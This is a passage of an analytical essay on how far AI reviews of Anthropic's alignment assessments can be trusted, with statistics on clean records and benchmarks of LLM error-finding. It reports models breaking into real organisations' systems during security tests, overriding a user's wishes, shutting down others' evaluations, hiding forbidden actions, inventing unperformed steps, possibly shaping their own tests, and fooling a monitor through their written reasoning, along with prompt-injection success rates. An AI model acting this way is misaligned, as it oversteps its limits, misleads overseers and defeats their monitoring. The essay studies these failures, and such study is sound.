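A similar argument applies to the experiment in which researchers suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 and the model became somewhat less honest and less thorough. If this happened because the model no longer suspected a test, its audit scores make it look better than it will be in ordinary use. If the suppression simply disturbed the model, the experiment can't show how much awareness matters. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because suppressing one of the meaningless patterns used for comparison reduced the model's remarks about being tested about as much as suppressing the real ones did. Either way, the experiment is a reason to trust the audit scores less.

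Outside readers can also object that the judges are closely related to the assessed model. Opus 4.7 summarised and rated the training transcripts of its successor, and a version of it without safeguards conducted half of the audit.

Mythos Preview hardly touched on any of this in its published review. It mentioned evaluation awareness only to credit the draft with acknowledging that such awareness might distort the results. The acknowledgement makes the draft candid on this point, but doesn't establish whether its conclusion holds despite the possible distortion.

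Mythos Preview also had no reason to notice one inconsistency, because Anthropic gave it only the alignment section. In the executive summary, Anthropic admits that Opus 4.8 is less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, but says that applying its safeguards "closes the gap between the models in practice". The results for browser use support this. But when the model was operating a computer, with safeguards on and extended reasoning enabled, an attacker who made 200 attempts succeeded in 57% of test cases (8 of 14), compared with 14% (2 of 14) for Opus 4.7. The gap is still large despite the small sample, and a reviewer could find it without access to Slack.

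The AI review contains facts that no outsider could have supplied. An outsider might suspect that Anthropic had no test for training-gaming, but could not rule out an unpublished one. A reader needs criticism from both insiders and outsiders to judge the Opus 4.8 assessment, and the published review contains little of the kind an outsider would make.

Human reviewers face the same limits when they have the same access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that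 catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. To challenge a judgment like that, a reviewer usually needs some of the evidence behind it as well as the developer's account.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

The hardest case for any reviewer is a fact that the authors don't know. One such fact came to light in July, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

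The dates matter for judging the reviews. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. After searching 141,006 test runs, Anthropic identified all three incidents the next day, and it published its account on 30 July. According to Anthropic, neither it nor the partner had known about the misconfiguration before that search. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything either.

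This search missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found more test runs with internet access, including one with a fourth incident from January. The table compares these dates with the cards that include an AI review.

| Card | What had already happened | What Anthropic knew |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | The January incident, and possibly the earliest of the other three | Nothing |
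| Opus 4.8, 28 May | The January incident and at least one from April | Nothing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | The same, and possibly more | Nothing |
| Opus 5, 24 July | All four | Three, identified that day |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | All four | The three it had disclosed in July, and the fourth since August |

For the first three cards, nobody had yet written about the incidents, so a reviewing model would not have found them even by searching every Slack channel in the company. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on the same day it identified the first three incidents. It does not give the date of that card's review, but a review of a near-final draft had probably finished by then.

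Soon afterwards, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The change came in the company's second risk report, published on 14 August, more than two weeks before the Fable 5.1 card. The incidents may not have been the only reason. Anthropic also revealed in the report that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Greater capability can raise the risk without any change in behaviour.

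The same blog post also reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests had a gap that affected protection against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic retroactively gave that category a worse rating too. A reviewer who compared drafts with staff discussions during those months would have found them in agreement, because staff did not know about the gap.

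The transcripts contained evidence of the security incidents. Giving the reviewing model access to them might have helped, but probably not much. Anthropic's first search missed one of the incidents even though the company knew what it was looking for. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A reviewer who was checking a draft and had no reason to be suspicious would not start a search on that scale.

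Even a reviewing model that had the right transcript might have misread it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the written reasoning, but about 50% when researchers showed it only the actions and their results. The monitor had in effect accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

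Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake. In July the company wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew the first claim, which it had based on what the models said they believed. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. A reviewer checking for candour would probably have passed the July account, since staff seem to have believed it at the time.

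A reviewer could, however, have asked which tests Anthropic was monitoring. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic states that it monitors most internal use of the model, "including both organic traffic and evaluation transcripts", and that this monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. In August it admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For these, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The two statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because tests in a partner's environment may not count as internal use, but a reader of the card could easily have assumed that the monitoring covered them. A reviewer who asked about this in May might have prompted someone to look at the transcripts before July, though the question itself would not have uncovered a break-in.

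No reviewer could have detected misalignment this severe from the behavioural tests, and Anthropic says its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of it. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has since added such tests.

### Why candour is still worth checking

These incidents show that the most important facts may be missing from both a draft and the developer's internal discussions. Comparing the two is still useful, because readers of a safety report have a more basic worry, which is that the developer knows about something bad and has left it out. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by the August report, on the presumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders have almost no way to test that presumption,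 but a reviewer with access to the internal record can do so at least partly.

If a report doesn't mention a problem, the problem may not exist, the developer may not have found it, or the developer may be hiding it. If the report passes a good check for candour, concealment is less likely. Readers can then concentrate on how hard the developer looked, which they can partly judge from the published methods. Passing the check is not evidence that the search was thorough, because an honest account of a poor search would also pass.

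The check also becomes more useful once somebody has found the problem. Anthropic's staff knew about the incidents from 24 July, so a later draft that played them down would have conflicted with the internal record. By the time of the Fable 5.1 card, Mythos 5 could compare the draft with reports of incidents that staff had escalated. The same comparison could not have revealed the break-ins in April or May.

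## What do time pressure and thin evidence do to an internal assessment?

Staff have to finish an assessment in time for the model's release, so it leaves out anything they haven't read, tested or explained by then. Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.7 draft mentions time pressure, but only in general terms, so readers can't tell how it affected the evidence. Anthropic's documents from 2026 contain more specific cases.

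### One day to test Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Before giving staff access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment check, because the model was so much more capable that a misaligned version might do damage inside the company's systems. During the check, only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, where a model carries out long tasks on real computers.

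A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They ran the automated behavioral audit at a larger scale, along with a version that suppressed the model's evaluation awareness. They also replayed a week of real coding prompts from staff and tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's cryptographic keys. The model refused to steal anything. It was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and staff got access on 24 February.

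Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. The 24-hour check had caught none of the most concerning behaviour. One version published a user's work on a public website against the user's wishes. A researcher asked another version to end one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In rare cases, the model appeared to recognise that an action was forbidden, took it anyway and tried to hide it.

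Time pressure was only one of the assessment's problems. Anthropic says that the short window encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures, and that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot. But the automated investigator also struggles to simulate very long sessions, which worried Anthropic most, and a small testing group cannot reproduce the variety of a whole company's work. An extra week with the same tools and people would have helped much more with the first two problems than with the last two.

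### Old snapshots, loose ends and early summaries

A model keeps changing until training ends, and some tests have to start before then. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an earlier version in the Petri comparison with other developers' models, and Andon Labs also tested earlier versions. Anthropic expected the version in the Petri comparison to be less robust than the final one, which would make the final model look worse than it is. That is plausible, but it was not measured. A test of an early version can miss a habit the model picks up late in training.

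Other results are available in time but remain unexplained. During the training of Opus 4.6, scores on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell modestly, and Anthropic could not say why. Such a fall could be due to sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides what it can do, but Anthropic did not believe this had happened. The unexplained fall also could not make the model look less dangerous than an earlier snapshot had been, because Anthropic based its capability assessment on the scores of every snapshot it had tested.

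A result that looks reassuring can also be hard to interpret when its cause is unknown. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was less likely than other recent models to say it suspected it was being tested, but said the cause of this change was unclear. Readers can trust the behavioral audit more if the model really suspects tests less often, but should trust it less if the model has only stopped writing its suspicions down.

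Anthropic has also had to correct summaries soon after publishing them. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, contributed to the assessment of Mythos Preview's welfare. One day after publishing the card, Anthropic changed its summary of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of the group's report. A more important correction was to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which came out with the card and argues that the model's overall risk was very low. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitors training. Readers of the first version could have believed that Anthropic had tested more of its defences than it had.

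The order of publication can matter too. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with a card that called the risk of high-stakes sabotage low, and published the full supporting report later, on 10 February. It had prepared the report before the launch, so its own decision-makers may well have seen the argument by then, but outside readers had not.

It is hard to know how much of this a later release date would have prevented. Authors also correct unhurried work, and Anthropic doesn't blame the schedule for any of these corrections. It did cite time pressure in one other case.

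### Opus 4.6 and its own tests

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It recognised that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the tests meant to measure it. It also warned that while development timelines stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

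Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular, because Anthropic may have relied in part on tests that the model had helped to repair. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the card, argues that Anthropic acknowledges the circularity without resolving it.

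The assessment was not wholly circular, because the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also tested the model, and staff saw how it behaved in ordinary work. But if a model misunderstands why a test is failing and a hurried engineer accepts its fix, the test may start passing cases that it should fail. An honest model could make this mistake, so evidence that Opus 4.6 had no hidden goals does little to rule it out. Someone would have to check the repaired code, or rerun some of the tests with code that Opus 4.6 had not touched.

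### How much people read

Anthropic opens each alignment assessment with a rough statement of the work behind it. These are the figures for four models:

| Model | Transcripts that experts inspected | Test transcripts generated | Training transcripts screened | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Hundreds or thousands | Tens or hundreds of thousands | A significant fraction | Hundreds of hours |
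| Mythos Preview, April | Hundreds or thousands | Tens or hundreds of thousands | A significant fraction | Many hundreds of hours |
| Opus 4.8, May | Hundreds or thousands | Tens or hundreds of thousands | A significant fraction | Over a hundred hours |
| Opus 5, July | Hundreds | Tens of thousands | 15% | Many person-days |

The stated expert time rises for Mythos Preview and then falls. This may be reasonable, since Mythos Preview was a much larger advance than usual and Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview. The time descriptions are also too vague for a firm comparison. "Many person-days" for Opus 5 could be the same amount of work as "over a hundred hours" for Opus 4.8, since fifteen eight-hour days come to 120 hours.

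The transcript entries are a little more informative. For Opus 5, Anthropic dropped "or thousands" from its description of how many transcripts experts read, and its opening list of methods no longer includes behavioural testing by outside partners, which appears in the three earlier lists. Models read more, as the audit grew from 2,300 sessions for Mythos Preview to about 3,200 for Opus 5. They also summarised about one and a half million training episodes for Opus 5, compared with several hundred thousand for Opus 4.8.

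Even the larger figures leave little time for each transcript. If experts read 1,000 transcripts in 100 hours and did nothing else, they would have six minutes for each, and some transcripts record hours of work by the model. People therefore rely on automatic screening to choose what to read, and a shorter schedule leaves them less time to check what the screening missed.

For the Opus 5 assessment, various Claude models read about 400 training transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 often made changes nobody had asked for, and that it disclosed them at least partly in every transcript read in full. A few hundred transcripts can't show that the model always discloses such changes.

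### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a model does something bad with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without a bad event is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the same 95% upper bound that applied earlier to transcripts the screening software had passed.

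After 10,000 clean uses, the upper bound on the rate of bad events is 0.03%, and after a million it is 0.0003%. If people go on to use the model 100 million times, the first record is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 bad events, and the second with zero to about 300. A developer who has seen 10,000 clean uses therefore can't tell whether the model will never misbehave or will do so thousands of times.

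If the 400 Opus 5 transcripts were a random sample and all contained unrequested changes, the upper bound on how often Opus 5 hides such changes is 0.75%. If only 100 contained them, the bound is about 3%, or 3,000 of every 100,000 sessions with unrequested changes.

The rule also shows how hard it is to prove that a rare problem has gone away. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts from early versions of Mythos Preview, and none in those from the final version. If the old rate had been exactly one in a million, it would take about three million transcripts from the final version with no cover-ups to show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen. Anthropic doesn't give the number of transcripts alongside this claim. It had changed the training with these behaviours in mind, which is a separate reason to expect improvement.

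All of this assumes that the monitor notices every bad event. If it catches only a fraction *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). With a monitor that catches one bad event in a hundred, a million uses with none detected give the same bound as 10,000 perfectly monitored ones.

Staff had used Opus 4.8 less than Mythos Preview before release, which weakens Anthropic's comparison of the two models' worst incidents. If two models behaved identically but one got ten times as much use, the worst incident would come from the heavily used model about ten times out of eleven, because it had more chances. Anthropic does not give the real ratio. Its other finding, that Opus 4.8 got around most kinds of restriction less often than the earlier models, is less affected, because a rate doesn't automatically fall when people use a model less.

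### Why real uses count for less

Real uses are not independent. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview most often tried to bypass restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from working. Such events come in clusters, so a thousand clean sessions on a day when everything works are only weak evidence about what the model will do during an outage. If 10,000 sessions consist of 100 kinds of situation with 100 near-copies of each, and the situation decides whether the model misbehaves, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

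Early uses also don't represent how the public will use a new model, because Anthropic's staff mostly give it the work of an AI company. Anthropic acknowledged that cover-ups might be more common in settings that offer more opportunity for them. Some early uses also involve snapshots that are never released, so even heavy internal testing may include few uses of the released version.

A test of Opus 4.8's resistance to prompt injection during browser use had both problems. Anthropic allowed up to ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and no attack succeeded with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate, but attempts in the same environment have a lot in common. Counting each environment once gives a bound of 2.3%. Professional testers had designed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and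 Anthropic warned that these attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. The 2.3% bound therefore applies only to attacks like these, and an attacker who studied Opus 4.8 might succeed more often.

The arithmetic is least useful for a model that behaves well to avoid being caught. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle do nothing wrong for many months, or act only in ways that nobody notices, and that its clean record would not be enough evidence of alignment. It finds this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because they are too poor at concealment to avoid eventually giving themselves away. But it gave this reasoning less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger step up from its predecessor. More use of the model would not solve this problem, so developers need other evidence, such as readings of the model's internals or tests of how well it can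 conceal things.

### Can a reviewer notice?

Many of these weaknesses leave traces in the internal record. Staff may complain about the schedule, write that a result needs rerunning, or name the snapshot they tested, and a reviewing model can compare those messages with the draft. Mythos Preview did something close to this for Opus 4.8 when it asked the authors to confirm that they had checked a claim on the released version. This kind of comparison can't reveal a missing test that nobody had time to think of, because the record won't mention it.

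An assessment's reviewer may also miss weak evidence because of the question it is given. In February, before the first published review, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 access to internal communications, most evaluation results and a lot of information about training, and asked for an overall assessment of Opus 4.6's values, goals and character. Opus 4.5 wrote about overeagerness and weaker safeguards in computer use. It did not mention that Opus 4.6 had helped to debug its own evaluations, although Anthropic disclosed this in the same card. Anthropic had asked about the model, not about the quality of the evidence. In later reviews, the reviewer is asked whether the draft reflects internal discussions. That is closer to a question about the evidence, but a reviewer can still answer it without saying how many uses or transcripts a conclusion rests on.

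Reviewing models may notice a gap in the evidence too late for anyone to fill it. They read near-final drafts, when authors can still add a caveat or correct a sentence but may not have time for a new experiment. This may be why Anthropic answered the request about multi-agent behaviour in Opus 5 with a plan for future assessments.

Disclosing a weakness is better than hiding it, and the Opus 4.6 case drew attention only because Anthropic had disclosed it. But *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for the detail and still argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". A disclosure gives readers reason to be less confident when the developer has already decided to release the model. Readers also need numbers to know how much less confident to be. Anthropic described the internal use of Opus 4.8 as "smaller scale", which could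 mean half as much use or a hundredth.

A caveat should also change the conclusion it applies to. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* praises Anthropic for its honesty about the limits of its methods, but finds some of its verdicts more confident than those methods warrant. Anthropic went further than usual in April, when it admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It did not yet know about the misconfigured security tests it would discover in July.

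### The costs of waiting

The obvious remedy for time pressure is to release models later. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complains that Anthropic now releases models a month or two apart and gives outside testers only days. He had spent years criticising OpenAI for very short evaluation periods. Yet he thought releasing Opus 4.6 was correct, even though he believed the process behind the decision was breaking down. These views are compatible because a rushed assessment can still reach the right answer. But when it reaches the wrong one, the developer may not be able to tell.

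Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview's potential, especially for cyber defence, justified risks that seemed manageable, and each week of delay would have left defenders without a tool for finding weaknesses in important software. People also keep using the older model in the meantime, and it may behave worse. Anthropic found even the early versions of Mythos Preview less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. However, it also compared the new model to a climbing guide whose skill takes clients to more dangerous places. The added danger can more than cancel out any extra caution, so a model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm.

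The benefit of waiting depends on what the developer does with the time. A few more days are enough to rerun a test on the final version or investigate a strange score. Collecting more clean uses helps less and less, since the first 10,000 bring the bound to 0.03% and the next 10,000 only lower it to 0.015%. Some problems may not appear until many people use the model for real work, as happened after the 24-hour check.

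Anthropic chose a middle course for Mythos Preview by giving it only to selected partners for cybersecurity work, and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm. This lets evidence build up while mistakes do less harm. But the partners use the model for a narrow kind of work, so a clean record with them would be weaker evidence of how it would behave with the general public.

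## How good are language models at finding faults in technical reports?

A reviewing model can miss a fault even when it has the right draft and the right messages. Measuring how often this happens would require giving models AI developers' safety reports with known faults and counting how many they find. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The nearest evidence comes from safety arguments in other industries and from scientific papers, in which researchers have planted hundreds of errors for models to find.

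Most of these tests measure recall, the share of real faults that a reviewer finds. Fewer measure precision, the share of reported faults that are real. A reviewer can increase its recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without some idea of how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

### Tests on safety arguments

Engineers who build cars, aircraft or medical devices often have to write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, secure or reliable enough for its purpose. These can be longer than a system card, and one for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to write prompts for four models, which reviewed cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best.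 The models could detect and describe some problems, but they sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too generic to be much use. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

The reviews were scored for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could do well on all three and still miss the most important fault, so the scores don't measure what share of the faults the models find. All four models are also much less capable than those Anthropic uses as reviewers.

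A study closer in subject, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), used language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts normally give estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. The models estimated how likely each objection to a safety argument was to hold up. The objections were already listed, so the exercise doesn't show whether the models would have thought of them.

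### Planted errors and real ones

In the 2026 tests on scientific papers, the best single systems found about 70% of planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, and the commercial service Reviewer3 found 30. All the systems together found 93.

The models found Litvak's first set of errors so easily that Litvak replaced it with subtler ones, many made by deleting text. GPT-5.5's recall of 71% therefore depends partly on how difficult Litvak chose to make the errors.

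Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested the most capable models on 24 papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 71.6% of the errors when run inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program. The program has the model read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims, which helps it notice contradictions between distant sections. With a single prompt instead, GPT-5.5 found 59.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 found 68.1% with the program and 54.3% without it. Six models together found 83.3%, so different models miss partly different errors, although related models may miss more of the same ones.

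These figures may overstate how well models find the faults that experts care about. Nguyen and colleagues used one model to write the errors and another to filter them, and models may be better at finding the kinds of mistake that models write. The researchers checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 valid, which supports the benchmark but doesn't show that the errors resemble those in real papers.

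Real errors are harder to collect than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough for a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21.1% of them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used only the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these with one prompt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 of the 29, or 89.7%.

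This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 21.1%. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge using a more lenient grader, which accepts any logically equivalent description of an error. The older figure also covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% when given four attempts. Memorisation could also have helped the newer model. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024 onwards so that 2025 models would be unlikely to have seen them in training, but a 2026 model may have been trained on the retraction notices.

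Two other tests from late 2025 fall between these results. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 planted errors that each undermine a paper's key claims, GPT-5 found 39.1% when it could name ten candidates per paper. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It found 60% of the 90 mistakes they had planted in their own papers. The same model's recall can thus vary with the errors planted and how researchers count a hit.

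### False alarms and severity

SPOT also gave the most discouraging precision figure, 6.1% for o3. Son and colleagues counted every complaint that didn't match a known error as false, although they acknowledged that a model could find a real error that nobody had recorded. Bianchi and colleagues had people check the complaints instead. Of the 316 mistakes their AI checker reported in 60 published papers, 263 were real, a precision of 83.2%. They had told the checker to ignore subjective matters and added a second pass to remove false positives, so this figure doesn't apply to reviews that also judge emphasis or candour.

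A precision of 83% can still leave a reader with too many complaints. The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 published papers that Bianchi and colleagues ran it on. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made an average of 16 comments on good machine-learning papers and 22 on weak ones. The number of comments therefore reflected quality to some extent, but papers in both groups usually drew complaints.

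Anthropic's reviewing models give an overall verdict, so they also have to judge which problems are serious. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, people labelled 86 as potentially substantive, and the checker gave the same label to 62 (72%) of those. If it finds 60% of serious mistakes and labels 72% of those as serious, it will find and correctly label only about 43% of all serious mistakes. This estimate is rough because it combines results from planted and natural errors, but it shows how a model's verdict can be less reliable than its search for errors.

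A model can also lose correct findings when it writes them up. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a review system built for AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and tested on 783 planted errors. The complete system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The stage that specialised in errors about a paper's significance found 53.3% of them, but the final reviews mentioned only 44.8%.

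A short review may well leave out faults that the same model would have included in a long list. This matters for reading Anthropic's reviews, because the prompt asks for high-level considerations and the public sees a short opinion. Reviewer3, which makes only a few high-priority comments, came last in Litvak's test and found only 26.5% of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to reach its 71 in Litvak's test.

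### Which faults models find and which they miss

Three of the tests report recall for different kinds of fault. Nguyen and colleagues' figures are for GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, and Biswas and colleagues' figures are for their complete system.

| Test | Found more often | Found less often |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Flawed experiments or analysis, 85%; false claims, 83% | Faulty reasoning, 70%; small edits to formulas and numbers, 47% |
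| Biswas and colleagues | Correctness, 76%; evaluations, 75%; the paper's story, 67% | Presentation, 57%; significance, 45% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Mathematics, 67%; tables and figures, 62% | Text, 56%; cross-references, 54% |

Mathematics was the easiest category for the checker built by Bianchi and colleagues, but small mathematical edits were the hardest for GPT-5.5. The categories differ, since the first includes flawed derivations and the second consists of changes like a reversed sign or an altered subscript. Some of those edits may also not have been real errors, because most of the doubtful cases in the hand check were altered numbers and empirical claims.

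Language models seem able to notice when a report's summary contradicts its details. At Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI systems, three models from different developers reviewed every submission. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that all three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents. This is a single example, but a model reviewing a system card could make the same kind of check.

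Models do worse when the evidence is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests this with legal citations. Models nearly always noticed when a court opinion cited the wrong case. When it cited the right case but the wrong passage, they found only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest mismatches, often because they accepted a shared topic as support. No model had both high recall on these examples and few false alarms. An alignment assessment contains many similar pairs of claims and evidence. Mythos Preview did notice one weak pair in the Opus 4.8 draft, which concerned speculation about graders.

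The clearest weakness of language models is that they miss omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. To create one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, along with its details of preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting data). A careful referee would ask about the missing information, because without it a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

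Models also seem less likely than people to comment on whether a paper is worth writing. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with those of human reviewers at two machine-learning conferences. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. If this carries over to safety reports, a model might check many individual results but not whether the whole set of tests could support the conclusion.

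### What happened when conferences used them

AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system reviewed them all in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, but also considered them more likely to contain errors and to overemphasise minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Participation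 was voluntary and there was no answer key to check the reviews against, so the survey measures respondents' opinions of the reviews, not the reviews' accuracy.

Other tools had similar problems when deployed. Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted to two computer science conferences in late 2025 and early 2026, using an older model than the one in its SPOT test. More than 90% of the authors who answered its surveys found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other called it mostly or entirely factual. A recurring complaint was that the tool called correct proofs wrong. On the public version of OpenAIReview, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and Nguyen and colleagues attributed 109 of the dislikes to false alarms. Authors can tolerate false criticisms because they know their own work and can quickly discard a bad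 comment, but readers of a system card can't easily dismiss a criticism based on messages they have never seen.

The best-designed experiment in this area is an older trial with a different purpose, which was to improve human reviews (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). At ICLR 2025, another AI conference, a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave reviewers private feedback on their reviews, and the researchers chose at random which reviews were eligible. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews that had adopted much of the feedback, two researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Acceptance rates did not change significantly.

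The trial shows that AI feedback can lead people to write clearer reviews, but it did not test whether they found more errors. To limit false alarms, the designers allowed the system to flag a reviewer's misreading of the paper only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. As a result, it rarely flagged any.

### How well people do

Human reviewers also miss many faults. In a trial that Schroter and colleagues published in 2008, the medical journal *BMJ* sent its reviewers three reports of randomised trials, each with nine major errors added. The reviewers found about 30% of the errors on average. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the three reports, each reviewed by between 418 and 522 people.

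GPT-5.5's 71% is more than twice the *BMJ* reviewers' rate, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the papers and errors were different. The *BMJ* reviewers were also writing ordinary reviews, and someone who has found two fatal flaws may see no reason to continue. A fair comparison would give models and people the same papers and instructions. Models can find things that experts have overlooked, and *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes one such case, a bug in a cryptography paper.

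People also struggle to notice omissions, so replacing a reviewing model with a human referee would not remove the problem. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. The deficiencies were not planted, so the study may be closer to ordinary reviewing than the *BMJ* trial.

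### From a paper to a safety report

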